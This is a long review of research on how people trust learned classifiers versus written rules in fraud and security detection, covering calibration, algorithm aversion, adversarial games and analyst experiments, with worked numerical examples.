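*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) describes rule-based systems as still dominant in security practice, and says that security centres need detectors they can interpret and adjust to their own circumstances. Six of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed said that nobody should use a learned classifier alone. One researcher estimated that rules handle over 90% of detection and machine learning handles the rest.

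How much to trust the classifier in such a combination depends on what the rules already catch. For example, a bank might screen 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its rules have a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its learned classifier has a hit rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. An alarm from either one sends the payment to an investigator. If the two make their mistakes independently, the alarms divide like this:

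| | All alarms from the rules | All alarms from the classifier | Alarms from the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 70 | 14 |
| Genuine | 100 | 999 | 998 |
| PPV | 44% | 6.5% | 1.4% |

If a call costs 5 dollars and each fraud caught saves 200 dollars, phoning is again worthwhile above a PPV of 2.5%. The classifier would meet that threshold if the bank had no rules, but the rules have already found most of the fraud it finds. Phoning about the 1,012 extra alarms would cost 5,060 dollars and save only 2,800.

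A more cautious classifier would be more useful here. With a hit rate of only 50% but a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would add 10 detected frauds and about 100 false alarms, a PPV of 9%. This supports the practitioners' preference for running learned tools with few false positives beside their rules, even if those tools miss more fraud. The conclusion would change if the classifier specialised in fraud that the rules can't describe, since the rules would have missed more of the fraud it found.

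Another arrangement puts the classifier after the rules. *Ruling the Unruly* notes that methods for sorting, ranking and grouping a detector's alerts often use machine learning. Analysts can still read the rule behind each alert, but the classifier can't find an attack that no rule has flagged, and it can hide a real attack by ranking its alert too low. The fraud systems described earlier do the reverse and apply written rules to a model's score. Mink and colleagues suggest combining the two more closely, by having a model propose new rules based on the analysts' existing rules and past data. The analysts could review and edit what the model had learned, but they would still need to test how often the new rules were right.

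### Unused models in a financial organisation

In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) studied a large international financial organisation whose cybersecurity staff made little use of the AI tools available to them. They interviewed six security analysts, six data scientists and three leaders. The department had long relied on rules, and an in-house data science team was building learned models for it.

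The analysts described scrolling through endless routine events and hoped that a model would take over some of the work, but several didn't trust the models they had. One felt more confident checking the logs personally because it wasn't clear how the models worked. Slavova and Zhauniarovich argue that rules give analysts a sense of "control and transparency" because people can understand, predict and change them.

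That may be right, but the models also differed from the rules in other ways. Security teams often rejected models because they produced too many false positives, raised no new alerts or didn't work in real time. One data scientist said that after an unnecessary model had performed badly, the analysts "lost a lot of confidence in us". Their distrust came from the model's poor record and was partly directed at the team that built it. One analyst described a model that arrived without any explanation of its purpose or how it would fit into the analysts' work. Analysts might have reacted similarly to a rule that another department had imposed in the same way.

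Analysts also avoided the models because they feared for their jobs. One said this was the main reason colleagues opposed the technology. Such fear could make people resist a model they believe is accurate, and perhaps resist it more as it improves, so low use is an unreliable sign of low trust.

The data scientists couldn't always tell which models people were using. One suspected that analysts were afraid to admit in formal meetings that they had stopped using some models, though they spoke more freely in casual conversation. A model can therefore stay officially in service after analysts have stopped using it, and managers who count it as a second line of defence will overestimate their protection.

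This is detailed evidence about one organisation. Four of the six analysts had used machine learning or worked on projects involving it, so the most sceptical staff may be missing. Slavova and Zhauniarovich also say that the causes they propose are logical connections they haven't proved. Their claim that AI constantly adapts by itself, unlike rules, doesn't fit well with the manager's estimate that a model lasts six months at most, because somebody still has to retrain it.

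### The Navy test and a later survey

An older study shows that people can like a learned tool and still misread it. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy security analysts look for staged attacks on a simulated network. The analysts used two tools for 75 minutes each: a commercial malware detector that scored files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious), and Situ, which scored network traffic by how unusual it was.

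The malware detector also displayed a confidence level, which was always 100%. One analyst reasonably asked why anyone should trust the score, since a number that never changes can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Analysts had more trouble with Situ. The researchers had explained its scores beforehand, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how it calculated them, and some didn't grasp the difference between unusual and malicious activity. On average, 57% of the attacks that analysts thought they had found with Situ were harmless activity, compared with 28% for the malware detector.

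Even so, nearly all their comments about using the tools at work were positive. The study had no rule-based tool for comparison, and six people are too few to show much about analysts in general. But the results suggest that people have more difficulty when a score measures something other than what they need to know. This can happen with written rules too, as when an impossible-travel alarm goes off because an employee turned on a VPN.

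A more recent survey of 58 cybersecurity professionals also found more approval of AI than trust in it. In Boughton and Reid's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, 84% said AI had succeeded in filtering or reducing irrelevant alerts, but only 19% had a high degree of trust in its recommendations, and another 34% trusted it partly. The respondents came mainly through LinkedIn and the researcher's own contacts, and the survey didn't define AI or ask the same questions about rules, so it doesn't show whether 19% is low, high or normal for a security tool.

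The two main answers would be compatible if compliance were low and reliance high, since someone can check every recommendation the AI makes but never look at the alerts it filters out.

### Experiments that change only the description

In all of this field evidence, the rules and the models differed in accuracy, age, authorship and purpose, so nobody can say how much of the difference in trust arose because the models had learned from data. An experiment could settle this by showing two groups the same alarms with the same accuracy, and telling one group that written rules produced them and the other that machine learning did. No published experiment seems to have done this for intent classification.

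A comparison of trust in learned classifiers and fixed rules would need to keep accuracy equal, because accuracy strongly affects trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people took the role of a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets, with help from classifiers of varying accuracy. Accuracy affected their trust most, and explanations had a less consistent effect. All the classifiers were learned, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted equally accurate rules more.

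In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer had 468 participants choose one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The systems were 75%, 85% and 95% accurate, and the more accurate ones were less transparent. People favoured accuracy more in medicine than elsewhere, which suggests that the wish to understand a system depends on what it is used for. The design can't show whether people trust a transparent system more when accuracy is the same. The participants also chose from descriptions, without seeing the systems make decisions or facing an opponent.

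The closest experiment, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), varied only a system's name. In it, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated an employee's phone calls. Different readers saw it under different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model". The name affected how people evaluated the system, including how much they trusted it.

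A description can therefore change how much people trust a system when they know little else about it. However, that experiment didn't use the names "rules" or "machine learning", and it told readers nothing about the system's accuracy. The effect would probably be smaller for an investigator who has seen hundreds of a system's alarms turn out true or false, which is much better evidence than a name. It might be larger for a customer whose payment has just been declined and who knows only what the bank calls its system.

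Describing a classifier as one that learns could also make people trust it more. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that consumers are reluctant to trust an algorithm that makes mistakes, but trust it more if they think it can learn from them. People have less reason to forgive a fixed rule, which stays wrong until somebody rewrites it. But a customer whose payment is wrongly blocked may be mistaken in expecting the classifier to learn from the error, because the payment may never be added to the training data with the right label.

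Some practitioners told Mink and colleagues that for well-defined tasks they would choose a rule over an equally effective learned tool, because the rule would be faster and simpler. Someone could have this preference about which tool to run and still believe alarms from both equally.

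## Can experience teach the right level of trust when opponents adapt?

Someone who can't tell how a learned classifier reaches its outputs has to judge it by its record. They act on an output, see whether it was right, and trust the classifier a little more or less next time. People can learn how far to trust a weather forecast this way because they find out the next day whether it rained. A bank's fraud investigators never find out the truth about most payments, and thieves choose their next payments partly based on what the classifier missed.

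### Learning when every outcome is visible

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied this loop by asking 245 people to guess whether each of 20 strangers earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. An AI model recommended an answer each time and was right about 15 of the 20. After every guess, participants immediately learned whether they were right. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

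Li and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to the results. It assumes that each person is always in one of a few unobserved trust states. The state affects whether the person accepts the next recommendation, and each outcome changes the chance of moving to another state. Three states fitted best, and the researchers labelled them low, medium and high trust according to how often people in them accepted the advice. This model predicted people's choices better than one that assumes people estimate the AI's accuracy from its record and weigh the likely gains and losses.

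Wrong advice made a fall in trust more likely, whether or not the person had followed it. People in the high-trust state who accepted a recommendation were about 15 percentage points more likely to leave that state if the recommendation proved wrong than if it proved right. A larger penalty made trust slightly steadier, raising the chance of staying in the same state by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

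Trust recovered mainly through advice that people had rejected. When someone in the low-trust state rejected a recommendation, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to move to a higher state if it proved right than if it proved wrong. Correct advice that people had accepted brought no such improvement. At a bank, trust can rarely recover this way, because an investigator who dismisses an alarm doesn't phone the customer and so doesn't learn that the alarm was right. Li and colleagues warn that their model may not apply where people don't get immediate feedback.

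### The outcomes an investigator never sees

What an investigator finds out depends on what the classifier did and on how people responded.

| Case | What the investigator finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and the investigator phones | Whether the cardholder made the payment | The same day |
| Alarm, but nobody phones | That it was fraud, if the cardholder complains | Weeks later |
| Payment blocked without a call | Usually nothing | – |
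| No alarm | That it was fraud, if the cardholder complains | Weeks later |

Only checking produces quick evidence, so experience corrects mistakes that lead to too many checks and preserves those that lead to too few. An investigator who trusts an alarm too much keeps phoning to check and soon learns how often it is wrong. One who trusts it too little stops phoning and may never learn that it has improved. For payments the classifier doesn't flag, the lasting mistake is too much trust. An investigator who trusts the classifier too little will check some of these payments and find them genuine, while one who trusts it too much has no reason to look.

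People also form different views of the same fraud classifier because they see different results. Investigators mostly see its false alarms. Merchants who let it automatically block payments learn about missed fraud through disputes, but an honest customer whose payment was blocked may shop elsewhere without telling the merchant. Cardholders notice when their own payments are declined and seldom hear about thefts it prevented. Each group could draw reasonable conclusions from what it sees and still disagree with the others about how good the classifier is.

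A bank could fill these gaps by checking cases at random, but that is expensive when fraud is rare. In the original payment example, about one silent payment in 9,900 is fraudulent, so finding ten of them would take about 99,000 calls and cost nearly 500,000 dollars. The bank could test blocked payments by letting some through to see what happens. If half of the blocked payments are fraudulent and each fraud costs 200 dollars, letting 100 through would cost about 10,000 dollars, and the bank would learn the share that are fraudulent only to within about ten percentage points.

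Even when every victim complains, delays in complaints can lead a bank to overestimate its classifier. Suppose complaints take a month to arrive, and at the start of June fraudsters find a method that cuts the classifier's hit rate from 90% to 50%. At the end of June the latest complaints concern payments made in May, so the bank still believes the hit rate is 90%. By the end of July it has the complaints for June, but its average for the 12 months to June has fallen only to about 87%. By then the classifier has been missing half of all fraud for two months. The bank would notice the drop sooner if it looked at each month separately, but not before the complaints arrived.

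### Why a good record is weaker evidence against an opponent

An ice detector's weaknesses have no effect on where ice forms, but thieves look for a fraud classifier's weaknesses. Say there are ten equally common kinds of card fraud, and the classifier catches 98% of nine kinds but only 18% of the tenth. Its overall hit rate is

(9 × 98% + 18%) / 10 = 90%

If every thief switches to the tenth kind, the hit rate falls to 18% even though the classifier hasn't changed. If about 56% of them switch and the others carry on as before, it falls to 50%, as in the earlier example of adapting fraudsters. The 90% was correct for last year's mix of fraud, but it may not hold next year because thieves choose which kinds of fraud to commit.

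Thieves also learn faster than the bank. A thief knows which of their own payments were fraudulent and sees at once whether each one went through, while the bank has to wait for complaints. The classifier's errors therefore tend to be concentrated in the kinds of payment where thieves have had most success, and its average accuracy across all payments overstates its reliability there. It may still be excellent at judging ordinary purchases, so the sensible response is to lower trust only for payments that resemble the ones it gets wrong. But investigators may not know which those are until the complaints arrive.

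A long run of correct outputs can make matters worse by encouraging people to check less. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe how users relax after a model gets the first few cases right and can then miss a serious error. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency is similar, but it rests on experiments without an opponent. A patient opponent can gain more from this habit by waiting until people are least attentive, whereas an engine fault occurs at such a moment only by chance.

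### Giving up on a machine after seeing it fail

People often don't forgive an algorithm's occasional failure, even if its earlier successes had led them to check it less. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) compared people's willingness to use a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

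Dietvorst and colleagues report five studies in two kinds of forecasting. In one kind, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. Even so, participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. This held whether the human forecaster was the participant or somebody else.

This seems to contradict the automation-bias experiments, in which people followed a machine that was plainly wrong. The results probably differ because Dietvorst's participants saw the machine's errors, while Skitka's students apparently followed wrong instructions without looking at the gauges that contradicted them, and so had little reason to lose confidence. The errors that investigators see are mostly false alarms, so they may trust a classifier too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it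 doesn't.

Later work has qualified the 2015 result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies with paid forecasting tasks in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. That is an improvement only if the algorithm is worth using. Reich and colleagues studied one cause of the aversion, the belief that algorithms can't learn.

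Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. This result and Dietvorst's could both be correct, because Antoniou tested how people respond to a label, whereas Dietvorst's effect appeared after people had watched an algorithm make errors.

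None of these studies included an opponent, which affects whether losing trust quickly is a mistake. A forecasting algorithm that misjudges one case is no more likely to misjudge the next, so abandoning it for a worse human forecaster makes the forecasts less accurate. But a thief who gets one payment past a fraud classifier will probably try the same method again, so one newly discovered miss can be the first of hundreds. An investigator who immediately becomes suspicious of similar payments may be reacting sensibly. Abandoning the classifier altogether would still be wrong if investigators are no better at spotting the new method than it is.

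### When advice gets worse and then recovers

In the image-sorting experiment by Peters and Scharlau, the advice was about 90% correct for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% correct for one block each, then 90% again for three more. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the experiment. The published procedure includes feedback only for practice rounds, so in the main task people apparently had to judge the images themselves to notice that the advice had become worse.

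The paper is inconsistent about whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. The abstract reports a rise, but the results, discussion and conclusion all report that trust fell and distrust rose. In *AI study shows*, Paderborn University's press release about the experiment, Peters also describes a fall in trust. However, the sign of one published coefficient would normally indicate a rise. A fall is more plausible, and the public data could settle the question.

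If trust did fall, people may simply have been averaging everything they had seen. The design implies roughly these shares of correct advice at the five ratings:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct since the previous rating | 90% | 83% | 53% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct since the start | 90% | 86% | 75% | 79% | 80% |

Someone who went by the second row would lower their trust a little at the second rating and a lot at the third, then raise it only slightly. Peters and Scharlau describe a similar pattern, in which the first drop in accuracy hardly affected trust and the later recovery didn't restore it. They connect this to a common finding that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain. Simple averaging would also explain the pattern, without assuming that errors weigh more heavily than successes, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

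Averaging past results works well when accuracy is stable but poorly when an opponent can change it. Earlier successes keep the average too high after accuracy collapses, and the failures then keep it too low after a repair. A person who counted only recent cases would react faster but would also mistake more runs of bad luck for a real decline. In the block where advice was 75% correct, participants could expect about six wrong answers out of 24, compared with two or three in earlier blocks. Even a source that stayed 90% correct would give six or more wrong answers in about one block in 36.

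Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning helps. They told all participants beforehand that the AI was very good but could make errors. They also told half of them to stay cautious, use their intuition as a sign of possible errors, and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The warning made almost no difference. Advice improved sensitivity (d′) by 0.85 in the warned group and 0.89 in the other group, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The warned group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, and the other group accepted 46%.

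If the warning did any harm, it made people benefit slightly less from correct advice. A general instruction to be sceptical is likely to have this effect, because it does not help people tell good advice from bad. Participants received the warning only at the start. Peters and Scharlau mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance, so the timing may matter.

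Noticing an error may not teach people much either. In a later experiment, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) found that wrong classifications reduced people's capacity for visual attention, compared with correct ones, but found no sign that this effect helped people judge the classifications afterwards.

### Errors that people can recognise

When nobody tells people the right answers, they can still compare a classifier with their own judgment. Lu and Yin found that people judge a model largely by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This method is reasonable but limited, because it tests the classifier only on easy cases and people need its help mostly on hard ones.

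*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it matters which cases a model's errors fall on. In the study, 225 people identified birds in photographs with help from a model that was normally 96% accurate. Participants gave their own answer, saw the model's and then chose a final one. The researchers made the model err on five of the first 16 photographs. Some participants saw these errors on random photographs, and others saw them on the photographs people were likely to be most confident about. The last ten photographs were of medium difficulty, and the model got them all right.

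Both groups had seen the model make the same number of errors, so an accurate count would have led people in either group to trust it equally. But among people who had seen it fail on easy photographs, final answers matched the model's less often on the last ten photographs. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people. These people also said they trusted the model less, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07). The groups did not clearly differ in how often people switched to the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs. The severity of the model's errors seemed to make no difference.

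The experiment compared only two ways of distributing the five induced errors. It had no group without them, so it can't show how much the errors reduced trust overall. The random group also saw some errors on easy photographs, probably two or three of the five, which may have made the difference between the groups smaller.

A fraud team's trust in a classifier may depend on how embarrassing its errors are rather than how much harm they do. Investigators will remember a false alarm about a pensioner's weekly groceries because anyone can see it is absurd. A missed theft that looks exactly like a normal purchase does more damage but is easier to forget. Lu and colleagues point out that opponents might make a model look unreliable so that people stop using it, and suggest protecting the model especially well on cases where people are confident. A sudden run of obvious mistakes is therefore a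 reason to look for interference before deciding that the classifier itself has become worse.

### When attackers and defenders both respond to alarms

All the experiments described so far in this section had scripted errors. Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions*, analysed a game in which the opponent was another person. In an earlier experiment by Dutt, Moisan and Gonzalez, 100 pairs of people played 100 rounds each. In every round the attacker chose whether to attack, an intrusion detector reported a threat or no threat, and the defender chose whether to defend. They scored these points:

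| Attacker's points / defender's points | Defends | Doesn't defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | −5 / +5 | +10 / −15 |
| **Doesn't attack** | 0 / −5 | 0 / 0 |

Some pairs had no detector. For the others, the detector was right in 10%, 50% or 90% of rounds. After each round, both players saw what the other had done and how many points each had scored.

Game theory predicts something surprising here. Defending is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 20%, because that is where 5p − 5(1 − p) equals −15p. An attacker who attacks too often gives the defender a reason to respond to every alarm, so a clever attacker holds back until an alarm is only just worth acting on. If a share a of rounds are attacks and the detector is 90% accurate, this happens when

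0.9a / [0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)] = 20%

which gives an attack rate of about 3%. With a detector that is right half the time, and therefore useless, the predicted attack rate is 20%. The PPV is 20% in both cases. A defender who judged the two detectors by how often their alarms were true would think them equally good, although one of them had deterred most of the attacks.

The players acting as attackers instead attacked about equally often whatever the detector's accuracy. (The paper's background section describes them as holding back when alerts were accurate, but no such effect appears in its results for the same experiment.) Points in a game may be too weak a deterrent, or 100 rounds may be too few to discover the best strategy. The result doesn't support the hope that an accurate detector will keep attackers away, but these players were not criminals and had little to lose.

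The defenders did respond to the detectors. They defended in 63% of rounds without a detector, 60% with the useless one and only 29% with the one that was right 90% of the time, where they could mostly wait for an alarm. With the detector that was right 10% of the time, they defended in 46% of rounds. That detector is just as informative as the 90% one, because a defender can do the opposite of what it suggests. The defenders partly worked this out and defended more often when it reported no threat. But if they had learned to reverse it as well as others learned to follow the 90% detector, they should have defended about as rarely as those others did.

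Unlike investigators, these defenders saw the outcome of every round within seconds, yet they only partly learned how to use an unusual detector. Aggarwal and colleagues then ran a similar game with 68 new pairs, in which the detector was available in only half the rounds. Attack rates again hardly varied with the detector's accuracy. Defenders again defended less often with the 90% detector than with the 50% one, but this time they defended about equally often with the 10% and 50% detectors. Learning to do the opposite of what a bad detector indicates may be harder when it is often unavailable.

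The researchers also built computer models that base each choice on the results of earlier rounds. In the game without a detector, the best-fitting model of an attacker relied heavily on recent rounds, while the best-fitting model of a defender gave much more weight to older ones. If real opponents differ in this way, defenders will be slow to notice a change of tactics. This is at most a suggestion, because when Aggarwal and colleagues applied their detector models to the new game, only the version for the 50% detector predicted people's choices well.

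### How few studies include people

Research on how attacks affect people's trust is scarce. Fan and colleagues reviewed 9,275 papers, published from 2021 to 2025, on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). They narrowed the list to 5,719 by searching titles and abstracts for 15 terms related to people, then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, such as trust and decision-making. After checking by hand, they found that nine of the original papers dealt seriously with the people using the model.

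The exact number depends on the search terms and on what counts as serious. The list also covers only one kind of attack, so it may leave out work on fraud, spam or security games like the one Aggarwal and colleagues studied. Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true share would be only about 1%.

Fan and colleagues studied the timing of attacks in a simulation without participants, so their results don't add to the evidence about people. Their simulated users follow the model while a trust score is above a threshold and switch to their own judgment when it drops below. More frequent errors didn't always do more damage, because the researchers' rule eventually made these users stop following the model. The bird experiment measured how people responded to errors on different photographs, but it didn't test whether errors early or late in a sequence affect trust differently.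 To find that out, researchers would have to vary when the errors occur while keeping their number and difficulty the same.

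## Do confidence scores and explanations help people judge single cases?

Investigators can learn from experience roughly how good a classifier is overall, but not which individual alarms are wrong. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score to each output, and some add an explanation that lists the facts that most affected the score.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system is a weak substitute for information about each case, because even someone who understood the figure perfectly would not know which advice to reject. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, asked people to judge loan applications with advice from a system that was 75% accurate, and used analogies to explain that percentage. In two studies, with 281 and 248 participants, the analogies did not make people better at following right advice and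 rejecting wrong advice. Participants tended to follow the system too little, probably because they overestimated their own skill.

### From a raw score to a probability

A raw score ranks cases, but it usually isn't a probability. A fraud score of 85 out of 100 doesn't mean that 85% of such payments are fraudulent. Engineers calibrate scores by comparing them with the outcomes of cases the classifier hasn't trained on. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of doing this. The simplest is to divide the scores into bands and replace each score with the share of cases in its band that turned out to be harmful. If 4% of last month's payments scoring between 80 and 89 were fraudulent, a new payment with a score of 85 gets a probability of 4%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the same data. Isotonic regression fits any curve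 that never falls as the score rises, which makes it more flexible but also more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

Engineers check the result with a reliability diagram. They group new cases by stated probability, then plot each group's stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that were harmful on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If only 70% of the cases with a stated probability of 90% are harmful, that point lies below the diagonal and the score overstates the risk. The expected calibration error is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its number of cases.

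Isotonic regression reduced this error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for a rain forecaster that Nizri and colleagues built. The forecaster's accuracy stayed at just under 80%, because calibration changes the probabilities a model assigns to cases but hardly affects how well it distinguishes them. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, a fraud classifier that gave every payment a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying the fraudulent ones.

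### Last month's calibration and this month's thieves

Suppose a bank calibrates its fraud score in May, using three bands. As in the original payment example, 100 of its 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the 1,089 payments in the upper two bands raise an alarm. In June, 40 of the thieves whose payments used to score high learn to make their payments look ordinary, and nothing else changes.

| Band | Frauds in May | Probability shown in both months | Frauds in June | True share in June |
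|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 of 100 | 50% | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| Medium | 40 of 989 | 4.0% | 40 of 989 | 4.0% |
| Low | 10 of 98,911 | 0.01% | 50 of 98,951 | 0.05% |

The score now overstates the risk of high-scoring payments threefold and understates the risk of low-scoring ones fivefold. At the checkout, blocking a payment is worthwhile only if its risk is above 20%, so the bank was right to block high-scoring payments in May but loses money by blocking them in June. Scores in the medium band are as well calibrated as before, so an investigator who mostly phones about those payments would see nothing wrong.

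The expected calibration error, the usual summary, would also hide the problem. It rises from zero to only 0.06 percentage points, because almost all payments are in the low band, where the gap is tiny in absolute terms. This error is less than a tenth of the rain forecaster's error after calibration. A bank therefore needs to check each band separately and look at the money at risk in each.

It could recalibrate once the complaints about June arrived. The three probabilities would then be right for June, but the classifier would still miss half the fraud, and the thieves might have changed their methods again.

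### Do people decide better with calibrated scores?

Two experiments seem to disagree about this. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answers. The advice was scripted and correct on ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, correct advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium-confidence labels.

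The experiment defined "well calibrated" more strictly than usual, counting any high-confidence error as miscalibrated. Under the usual definition, one in ten of the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 90% is still harmless. Every participant also saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, so nobody used a consistently calibrated system. Someone who followed all high-confidence advice and ignored all low-confidence advice would produce the same pattern without any sense of which labels to believe.

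So the experiment mainly shows that people act on confidence labels. Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence than when it was labeled low-confidence. The puzzles were also so hard that people working alone in a pilot got about 26% right, when guessing would give 20%. Participants therefore had little besides the label to guide them. An investigator with a full case file might depend on the label less.

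Nizri and colleagues came closer to testing calibration in the ordinary sense and found that calibration alone made little difference. In their first experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain on each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay and could revise their rating. In both experiments, participants then saw the outcome and rated their trust in the model. Different groups saw raw probabilities, calibrated ones, or either kind with a further correction.

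The correction comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The probability a person perceives, w(p), depends on the stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Earlier research on Americans estimated γ at 0.71. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. To correct for this, the system displays about 90% when the calibrated probability is 79%, so that the reader perceives roughly 79%.

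People's ratings followed the model's predictions most closely when the probabilities were both calibrated and corrected. This combination did significantly better than every alternative in both experiments, except for the corrected raw probabilities in the loan task. Calibrated probabilities without the correction worked about as well as raw ones. Although people's ratings differed between versions, their stated trust was again much the same for all of them except a control in which the outcomes were random.

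People who agree more closely with a model don't necessarily make better decisions. The correction may also have increased agreement for a reason other than the one in the theory. It pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%, which makes differences between cases easier to see, and that alone could make people's ratings follow the predictions more closely.

The correction could also backfire in fraud detection, where most probabilities are small. A payment with a 4% chance of being fraudulent would appear as about 1.1%. An investigator who goes by feel might respond sensibly, but one who knows that a call is worthwhile above 2.5% would not call about this payment. A bank that adjusts its scores has to adjust its thresholds as well, or show the real probabilities to anyone who calculates with them.

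Researchers disagree about whether systems should distort confidence scores. In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues that both papers discuss, people became more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Fregosi and colleagues warn that this is risky when people can't tell that the AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The risk is greater when the AI faces an opponent, because thieves look for cases where its confidence is misleading.

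### Telling people what a score means for their decision

Even when a probability is accurate, people still have to decide how to act on it. An analyst who sees a 12% chance of an attack may close the alert because 12% sounds low, even though an attack could cost a hundred times as much as a check. Showing the threshold for investigating beside the score might help, especially for practitioners who are uncomfortable getting probabilities instead of verdicts.

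*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display of this kind for security operations centres. It shows a calibrated probability, a rough indication of uncertainty and a recommendation to escalate the alert if the probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did for blocking a payment at the checkout. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold 1/11, or about 9%.

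The test used a public set of network records and no human participants. Three fixed rules simulated analysts using three displays. One rule escalated alerts when the raw probability was at least 50%, another when it was at least 70%, and the third applied the 9% threshold to calibrated probabilities. With one of the two classifiers, missed attacks fell from 23,693 under the first rule to 2,286 under the third. False alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396, but the total cost fell by 83%.

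Most of this gain probably comes from moving the threshold. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a rule that escalates at 9% will usually do less harm overall than one that escalates at 50%, regardless of what the screen shows. The simulation changed the threshold and the calibration together, so it can't separate their effects. The uncertainty indicator contributed nothing, because it only escalated alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%, which the 9% threshold already escalated.

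We don't yet know whether analysts would follow such a recommendation. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study in which 40 participants will decide whether to escalate the same alerts under each display. The simulation also gives the twenty-thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, which is unrealistic for a centre that already has more alerts than its staff can read.

### Fraud analysts and real payments

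The most relevant evidence comes from two studies of fraud checks at the same online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high ones. Analysts review most of the payments in between, where the model is least certain. In each study, three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments from late 2019 with known outcomes. They worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added too.

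The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced these lists. In principle, an investigator could use the list to check whether the classifier has already counted a changed delivery address. If the address isn't listed, though, the classifier may still have counted it, because the list shows only six of the 111 facts the model used.

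*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) measured the analysts' accuracy and speed. The analysts could only approve or decline each payment. They reviewed 200 payments with the data alone, 200 with the score, and 300 with each kind of explanation. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the study under more realistic conditions. They kept the real 15% share of fraud among reviewed payments and used 500 payments for each condition. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers counted every escalated payment as a correct decision but added ten minutes to the time it took. They also included two kinds of meaningless explanation,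 one listing randomly chosen facts and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last digit of the card number.

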